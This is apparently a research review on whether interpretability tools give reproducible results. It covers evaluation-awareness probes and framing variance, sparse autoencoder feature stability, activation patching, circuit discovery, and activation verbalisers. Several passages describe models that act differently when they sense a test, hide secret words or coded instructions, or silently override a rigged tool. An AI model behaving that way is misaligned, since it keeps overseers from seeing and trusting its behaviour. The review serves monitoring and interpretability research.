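Correlations over four points can easily be noise. Every evaluation framing gave both positive and negative signs, depending on its partner, but random slopes would produce that pattern 83% of the time. More convincingly, Noël split the test prompts into halves, calculated each pair's slope on both, and found that the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. A pair's slope is therefore not an accident of the test prompts, though it could still be an accident of these four models, since both halves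 used them. Both signs also appeared in six sizes of Qwen3 (from −0.622 to +0.999) and four of OLMo-2 (from −0.843 to +0.995), but most pairs in those families gave a positive correlation (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2).

The directions also varied much more with the framing pair than with the tasks. Two directions built from the same framing pair using different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding tasks would not reduce this difference, since the direction from a single task already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set.

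About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all 36 pairs of framings, while 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. The common part might be a general representation of being tested, or of something else the six evaluation framings share, such as a formal tone.

### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced *generalizability theory* in 1963 for measurements that depend on several choices, such as which examiner marks a test and which questions it contains. Each kind of choice is a *facet*. Researchers using the theory estimate how much of the variance in the scores comes from each facet and from combinations of facets, then predict how reliable the average score would be with more examiners or more questions. *Beyond classical metrics* (2026), a paper on physiological measurements, explains that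 reliability in this theory is always relative to a range of conditions that the researcher specifies.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows why the range matters, using simulated data in which language models rate 120 written requests by learners of English. When one model rated the requests five times with one prompt, the ratings agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement). But when Kishore counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

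In Noël's study, the things to compare are the models, and the facets are the framing pairs and the test prompts, which Noël divided into four blocks. The reliability of a ranking of models is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/(kn))

Here *k* is the number of framing pairs and *n* the number of blocks of test prompts that a researcher averages over. The four variances are:

- σ²m, the variance between the models' underlying average scores, which is what the researcher wants to detect
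- σ²mw, the variance that arises because different framings (or "wrappers") favour different models
- σ²mi, the variance that arises because different blocks of test prompts favour different models
- σ²res, the remaining variance that affects the ranking.

Averaging over *k* framing pairs divides the second variance by *k*, averaging over *n* blocks divides the third by *n*, and doing both divides the fourth by *kn*. The formula omits the effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that effect leaves the ranking unchanged. Researchers who care about the level of the score can use a stricter coefficient, Φ, which includes it.

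Suppose the four variances are 1, 40, 3 and 6. With one framing pair and one block, the reliability is 1/(1 + 40 + 3 + 6) = 0.02. With one framing pair and 100 blocks, it is 1/(1 + 40 + 0.03 + 0.06), or about 0.024. Using a hundred times as many test prompts barely raises the reliability because the second term, 40, shrinks only when the researcher adds framing pairs. With 40 framing pairs and 10 blocks, the reliability is 1/(1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.43.

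The real figures are similar. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores, and the reliability with one framing pair and one block was 0.018. Framings that favoured different models contributed 13.4 times as much variance as test prompts that did so. Noël estimates that unlimited test prompts would raise the reliability only to 0.021, and that unlimited framings, with the study's number of blocks, would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël also calculated that about nine framing pairs would reach that standard if the models truly differed as much as their published scores suggest. But those scores span 0.102, while the averages over all 36 framing pairs span only 0.023.

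The 0.8% shows that scores from a single framing pair cannot rank the four Qwen models, but given this narrow range, it doesn't show that the probes detect nothing. Even a good probe would get a low reliability coefficient if the models recognise tests about equally well. On OLMo-2, the model accounted for 13.1% of the variance and the reliability was 0.263, so ten framing pairs would be enough to reach 0.80.

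All these estimates come from a handful of models, so they are probably imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the same theory to the safety scores of five models and reports a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Noël gives no interval for the main coefficient and says that the Qwen2.5 figures are based on only three degrees of freedom. In all three families, however, framings reordered the models more than test prompts did.

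Another objection is that Noël designed the framings rather than sampling what researchers write, and a more varied set produces more variance. Noël replies that the correlations in both published studies fall within the range found across the 36 pairs. That is reasonable, but the range runs from nearly −1 to nearly +1, so it would contain almost any published value.

The framings may also differ in meaning. Kishore warns that rewording a prompt creates a different instrument if it changes what the prompt measures. Noël's evaluation framings include a public leaderboard, a certification and a supervised trial of the model's conduct, and a model could reasonably represent these as different situations. In that case, some of the variance that counts as error under the theory reflects real differences between kinds of test. A comparison that uses only one framing would still be misleading, but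 researchers should then report each kind of awareness separately instead of averaging over them.

### What a meaningless direction scores

The usual measure takes the best of many layers and ignores whether the probe ranks the prompts forwards or backwards. Even a meaningless direction will therefore score above zero. To find out how far above, Noël adapted the idea of control tasks to these probes, using the questions that Manek had released. Manek's direction is the average difference between two activations for each question, one for each answer. Noël reversed a random selection of these differences before averaging:

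d = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

The *label-permuted* direction *d* comes from the same prompts, model and layers, but the signs no longer indicate which answer means "test". Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, these directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, while the label-permuted directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. The score exceeded the control by two standard deviations for one model in the first format and for two different models in the second.

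Meaningless directions can do this well partly because the two kinds of prompt look so different. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are requests from real users. A classifier given only which words occurred in each prompt separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, and "write" and "me" to deployment. Prompts that differ in so many ways produce activations that differ along many directions, so an arbitrary direction is likely to pick up some of the difference. Noël found the same problem with a standard set of prompts for studying refusal, which a word-based classifier separated with the same AUROC. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept beat the control by two standard deviations.

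Nguyen and colleagues included a random direction as a control, and it had an AUROC of only 0.517, compared with 0.816 for their probe. But they used plain AUROC at one layer, so random directions that rank the prompts backwards can cancel out those that rank them forwards. Their control is a fair test of a single probe fixed in advance, but a weaker test of a score that takes the best layer and ignores the sign.

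Experiments confirm that these probes can respond to a prompt's format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the evaluation examples and chat messages as the deployment examples. Another model then rewrote chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without suggesting that they were part of a test. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe's classifications, so it was responding to layout rather than formality.

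A second probe, trained on examples of both classes in both formats, made this mistake on only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probe had learned the context. But all the deployment examples came from one collection of chats, while the conversational "evaluation" examples were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and contained no sign of a test. The second probe may have learned to recognise the chat collection's subject matter, a shortcut that balancing the formats does not remove.

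### Choices the published method leaves open

Two researchers who use the same prompts can still get different scores, because published descriptions omit details of the procedure. These may include which layers count towards the maximum, whether the average includes blank tokens, whether the software shortens long prompts, and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with one published description, and added them to the analysis as another facet. Differences between the versions accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

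Chaudhary and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The default template gave a substantially higher peak score than the other two. They kept the default, reasoning that the developers had optimised the model for it. That choice is sensible, but the resulting score depends on the template as well as the model.

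Noël then rechecked the two published studies using the data both groups had released. Chaudhary and colleagues' result held after the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models usually have more layers, so picking the best-scoring layer gives them a higher score by chance. Subtracting this expected gain lowered the correlation between score and log model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. The label-permuted control would be a harder test, but it would require rerunning all 15 models.

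Manek's finding that the best layer shifts with model size has weaker support. The highest-scoring layers have nearly the same score, so small changes decide which one ranks first. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. The best layer may still shift with size, but this method cannot show it.

Noël attributes the two studies' disagreement about model size to framing. This seems doubtful, because both describe building their directions from a synthetic set of 203 question pairs, apparently the same set. The 36 framing pairs show that wording can reverse the trend, but not that it did so here. The studies also compared different models. Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both tested, and they agree that its scores do not rise steadily with size. Chaudhary and colleagues left this family out of their main analysis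 because they suspected that its training data included benchmark data. Noël found that the smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones under exactly half of the framing pairs, so the unusual pattern does not by itself establish contamination.

### Where the researcher reads the activation

The readout position can matter as much as the prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that said the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested it on questions from the honesty benchmark MASK and on real user messages, reading the last token of each prompt. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

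In five models, the probe worked best somewhere from the early to the later layers. In Nemotron 49B, its AUROC reached about 0.8 in the first few layers and then fell to chance, so Heidari and colleagues tried averaging the score over all the prompt's tokens. The probe then separated the two kinds of prompt from the middle layers onward, but it ranked them backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.3. As a result, a cut-off they had set using mathematics and trivia-style questions gave worse-than-chance accuracy on MASK.

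Nemotron seems to lose the distinction after its first layers when the probe reads only the last token, but seems to preserve it in the middle layers when the probe averages over tokens. The reversed sign makes the averaged result uncertain too. The benchmark questions and user messages differ in topic, style and length, and the averaged score may reflect one of these differences. Heidari and colleagues do not know why Nemotron behaves differently, but they suggest that its training may have spread the relevant information over more tokens.

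A probe's score can also be hard to interpret when the probe is built and applied at different token positions. Manek built directions from the token that contains the answer but scored new prompts by averaging over all their tokens. Manek therefore warns against reading a higher score as "more like an evaluation" and uses the probe only to measure separation.

However, readout position does not explain the effect of framing. When Noël read the last token instead of averaging over tokens, the cosine similarity between directions from different framing pairs fell only from 0.37 to 0.35.

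### Why some readings survive rewording

Other probes have worked well despite changes to the prompt. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict, for example, whether a model's reply was unsafe or its answer correct. They described each activation by its angles to the activations for several hundred reference examples, which let them train a probe on one model and use it unchanged on another. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC, and they remained robust when the prompts changed. However, on one set of questions about common misconceptions, the average AUROC fell from 0.891 on the original model to 0.725 on others, compared with a drop from 0.962 to 0.959 on a general knowledge test.

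Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, found even less sensitivity to wording. They interrupted Qwen3-8B while it was solving arithmetic puzzles, added a phrase such as "Final answer:" or "My current best answer is", and recorded the activations as the model answered. The activations from three wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. When they used these activations to guide a search for different solutions, accuracy was between 94.4% and 94.6% with every wording.

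The cosine of 0.95 is not directly comparable with Noël's 0.37. Fang and colleagues compared whole activations, which may share a large component unrelated to the answer. Noël compared differences between activations, and the subtraction removes any such component. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting a shared component of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The nearly constant search results are therefore better evidence of stability than the cosine of 0.95.

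The stable and unstable cases differ in whether the wording defines the property being probed. In Fang and colleagues' puzzles, the reasoning so far largely determines the answer, and the added phrase only prompts the model to state it. Bakker and Louizos took their labels from an answer key or a separate safety classifier, so rewording a prompt did not redefine the property. They also kept the probe fixed and changed the prompts they applied it to, which is a milder test than building a new probe from each wording. In Noël's experiment, the framing is the only difference between the two classes, so a new framing changes what the probe learns to detect.

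Rewording also matters more when researchers want to detect small differences. A monitor that separates safe from unsafe replies with an AUROC of 0.95 will remain useful if rewording shifts that figure by 0.05. The same shift could easily reverse the order of the four Qwen models, which were separated by only 0.023 after Noël averaged over the framings. These explanations fit the available cases, but the studies used different models, tasks and measures. A direct test would repeat Noël's 36-pair design for a property with an outside label, such as whether an answer is correct, and check whether the directions still diverge.

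## Do searches for features and circuits find the same ones twice?

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has already named, and the examples the researcher chooses determine much of the result. Other methods search for structure without using labels. Some look for *features*, which are directions in activation space that each respond to something recognisable, such as percent signs. Others look for *circuits*, the parts of a model that together produce a behaviour. If a model has one true set of features and circuits, two independent searches should find the same ones.

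### How a sparse autoencoder divides up an activation

The individual numbers in an activation often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, its *dictionary*. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation *h* into a list of strengths *z*, one per feature, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d* and adds up the results with a constant *b*:

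ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Training adjusts both halves to make this loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on the strengths)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction ĥ is from the original, and the second penalises using many features. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 768 numbers of a GPT-2 activation using a dictionary of 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

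The loss does not measure what the features mean. Researchers label them after training, usually by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate each one. Before training, they choose the dictionary size, the sparsity rule, the training data and a random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They may have scientific reasons for the first three choices, but the seed is arbitrary.

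### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with one in the other and maximize the average similarity. They matched encoders and decoders separately, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

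Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%. Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the proportion of features unique to one dictionary. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other dictionary responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who used only the second seed would probably have missed the first feature. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify that the model will never lie. But a dictionary could lack a feature for deception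 because of the seed used to train it.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each feature in one dictionary, counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. These results look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions, and their model and dictionary were smaller than the Llama ones.

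The unstable features also contributed less to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable and unstable features, and removing the unstable ones did much less harm, even though they removed four times as many because those are active less often. The descriptions of unstable features were more often about spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", whereas stable features included ones for the phrase "so as to" and for words that express uncertainty. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones.

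This is reassuring if the goal is a general picture of the model, but less so for safety research, because a feature that matters only in rare situations would also have little effect on average prediction.

### Two dictionaries for the same plane

Two dictionaries can disagree about individual features and still describe the same region of activation space. Suppose activations have three numbers and two SAEs learn these directions:

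| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.87, 0) |
| Second feature | (−0.5, 0.87, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Third feature | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Dictionaries A and B share their third feature. Among the others, no feature in A has a cosine above about 0.5 with any feature in B, so a researcher using the 0.7 threshold would report that only one feature in three reappeared. But both dictionaries reconstruct the activation (0, 1.74, 3) exactly, A with strengths 1, 2 and 3, and B with strengths 2, 1 and 3. In both dictionaries, the first two features span the plane of all activations whose third number is zero.

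Findings about the whole plane therefore stay the same when the dictionary changes, since removing the first two features from either reconstruction leaves (0, 0, 3). Findings about a single feature depend on the dictionary. Removing A's second feature leaves (1, 0, 3), while removing B's first feature leaves (−1, 0, 3), and the two results could affect the model's behaviour in opposite ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied an effective 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted for another dictionary's unstable features almost as well as for its own. A random subspace covering 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variation in any set of directions, so the close match between dictionaries is better evidence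 than the overlap alone.

They also built artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was reproducible. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but it may not explain all the unstable features in real models.

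### What changes the amount of agreement

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off near 8%. The sparsity rule had a larger effect, as these results for GPT-2 show. *Explained variance* is the share of variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
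|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older penalty method gives the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK. The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Larger dictionaries agreed less in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary size reduced the share of unstable features from 21.9% to 8.8% at one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at one layer of Pythia.

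Gerasimov and colleagues then trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. They call this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-scanning demonstration in which careless statistics appeared to show activity in a dead fish. Stable features nearly disappeared, but a language model could still write descriptions that accurately predicted when a feature would be active. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Reproducibility is the better test here, because it separated the trained model from the random one.

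SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can still learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. For a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, however, the share of features that matched the full-data dictionary by Paulo and Belrose's criterion was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Paulo and Belrose found that even dictionaries trained on identical data shared only 30–42% of their features, so 100% is not the right benchmark for these percentages.

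A looser criterion, which requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings pick the same partner, gives a very different impression. At 5 million tokens, 67% of features met it, although the partners were often not much alike. In another SAE, a feature for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a dictionary trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge as the data grow, but only if every best solution to the training problem contains the same features. That condition fails in the plane example, so more data would not show which dictionary is right.

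Which data are used matters as well as how much. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. Training on the varied samples produced features that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. A researcher could therefore make the features look more meaningful by training on a less typical sample of the model's activations.

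### Patching one run into another

A dictionary of features doesn't explain how a model uses them. To find the parts responsible for a behaviour, researchers often use *activation patching*, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
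2. In the corrupted run, it reads a changed prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it reads the changed prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component with the saved one.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the component probably carries information needed for the answer. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones are important.

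Which parts of a model appear important depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's tokens and found that GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts mainly in its early-to-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced this peak with noise, but it was two to five times smaller when they instead swapped the subject for a similar one. They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that real text never does. In a different task, attention heads that normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name split it almost evenly between the two names under noise (0.26 and 0.21).

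That task, *indirect object identification*, asks the model to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small usually answers "Mary", and Wang and colleagues had mapped a circuit of attention heads that does this, including three "name movers" that copy the answer. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and measured either the right name's probability or the *logit difference*, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. With either measure, they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Changing different words lets the researcher trace different information, so each map is correct but incomplete.

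The choice of metric can make a search miss a component. The circuit includes two heads that push the model away from the right answer. In one experiment, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a harmful head as detected only if it lowered the probability by at least about 0.027, and one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022. The same head was detectable when they measured the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

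Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a clean activation tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring just one brings the answer back, so both look important. But if researchers corrupt just one, the other takes over and the answer doesn't change, so both look irrelevant.

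### From importance scores to a circuit

Researchers turn such scores into a circuit by keeping the components or connections that score highly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that this step can amplify small fluctuations. If the cut-off is 0.50, a connection whose score rises from 0.49 to 0.51 enters the circuit, and a few such changes can substantially change the result. Yet researchers seldom report how uncertain a circuit is.

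*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests this by drawing four sets of 1,000 examples from the same pool and searching for a circuit in each. It measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. A standard automated method, EAP-IG, produced noticeably different circuits across the samples. A newer method, CEAP, was more stable and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well, so some of the variation came from the search method. But different sentence templates for the same task also activated different circuits, and a better search method would not remove that difference.

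Researchers check a circuit's *faithfulness* by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the score depends on how they do this. For the indirect-object circuit, the score changed when researchers disabled connections instead of whole components. It was lower when they replaced the disabled activations with ones from another prompt than with an average over many prompts, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average. The two replacements test the circuit on different tasks, because an average contains little trace of any particular name, whereas an activation from another prompt may introduce a wrong name that the circuit has to outweigh.

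### Several explanations that all pass

Better experimental practice would reduce these disagreements, but it might not leave a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An explanation of the network should identify which steps it uses and where it carries them out.

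Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. They then assigned each unit a logical step that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a unit that does very little, so the total probably exaggerates the number of interesting alternatives. But their second search, which started from two candidate algorithms, also gave many answers. They changed the network's activations and checked whether its output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

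Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that a network with less spare capacity has fewer alternative explanations. These results show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being unique. They don't show how many explanations a large language model has, because nobody can enumerate its circuits.

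The second search is a form of *causal abstraction*, in which an algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. For the indirect-object task, a simple algorithm might store the order in which the names appear and use it to choose the answer. A researcher replaces the stored order with the one from another sentence, makes the corresponding replacement in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. To make the replacement in the network, the researcher needs an *alignment map*, which converts activations into a form where one part stands for the stored order.

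Researchers usually restrict this map to linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption, which Pimentel and colleagues also used in their argument about probes, is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible map can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by identifying the input, calculating the algorithm's stored value, and choosing an activation that makes the network give the required output.

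The experiments went further than the proof, because the match also worked for networks that could not do the task. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match on the 410-million-parameter model only after full training, roughly following the model's own performance. The flexible map's success raises the same concern as the older dispute about selectivity, that a powerful probe could learn the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

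Testing an explanation on new cases is a partial safeguard. A flexible map had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in its training data. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can learn one that works on new cases. An explanation that still predicts the effects of interventions on new names, templates and tasks is therefore much harder to dismiss, though it may not be the only one.

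### Does the right answer have to be unique?

Several researchers argue that features and circuits can be useful even if searches don't find the same ones twice. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space instead of a complete list of what the model uses. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position for circuits, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics likewise describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that circuits are only one kind of description, and that researchers in the 1990s modelled some networks as machines that move between a fixed set of states.

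This reply is convincing when the descriptions can be translated into one another, as Celsius and Fahrenheit can. That is true of the two dictionaries in the plane example, but not of the explanations of the XOR network, which differ on the intermediate steps it computes. Each explanation may predict the outputs it was tested on, but they could lead to different predictions about what will happen when someone edits the network.

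How much uniqueness matters also depends on the claim. A monitor that uses one feature to flag suspicious replies only needs to work on new replies, even if another seed would have produced a different feature. Claiming that a particular feature was active, as a fact about the model's internal state, requires evidence that the feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a practical way to provide it. They pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, but it required several training runs. Even this would not support a claim that the model has no feature for deception, because the method discards features that rarely reappear.

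## When a second model describes activations, whose knowledge does it report?

A *verbaliser* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. It does not use a dictionary of features, so its output can be any statement. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether a statement came from the activations or from the verbaliser's existing knowledge.

### Putting activations into a question

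Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built verbalisers that answer questions. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model (the model under study) with some extra training. It works in four steps:

1. The target reads a prompt, and the researcher saves its activations at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
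3. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder. It first rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so the oracle receives the direction of *v* but not its size: h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖
4. The oracle answers in ordinary text.

The extra training used about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions given to the target, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the saved activations.

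Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on secrets that did not appear in the prompt. One test, a game called Taboo, used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On models that follow coded instructions while concealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The researchers tried two questions on separate prompts and used the better one for these figures. On one of their three tests of secrets, prompting the target model directly worked better than the oracle. They also warn that oracles often guess when they have little information.

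### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can teach it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a passage of English takes the place of the list of feature strengths. It consists of two models, both adapted from the target:

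1. The verbaliser receives one activation *h* in place of a token in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five snippets of text about it.
2. The reconstructor reads the snippets, without seeing *h*, and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a close estimate, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its estimates closer.

The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained:

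FVE = 1 − (loss / loss from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 1 and the NLA gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

This loss does not require the text to be readable, and untrained copies of the target produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This initial training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the loss raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbaliser close to its initial style. The descriptions therefore partly reflect another model's idea of what a language model represents, and the researchers acknowledge that this adds unknown biases.

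### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is strong confirmation because the data are independent of the NLA.

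In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the precomputed answer contributed more to the output than the tool's answer did.

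Evaluation awareness was harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Steering the model toward or away from evaluation awareness moved this rate in the expected direction. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some differences were within the noise.

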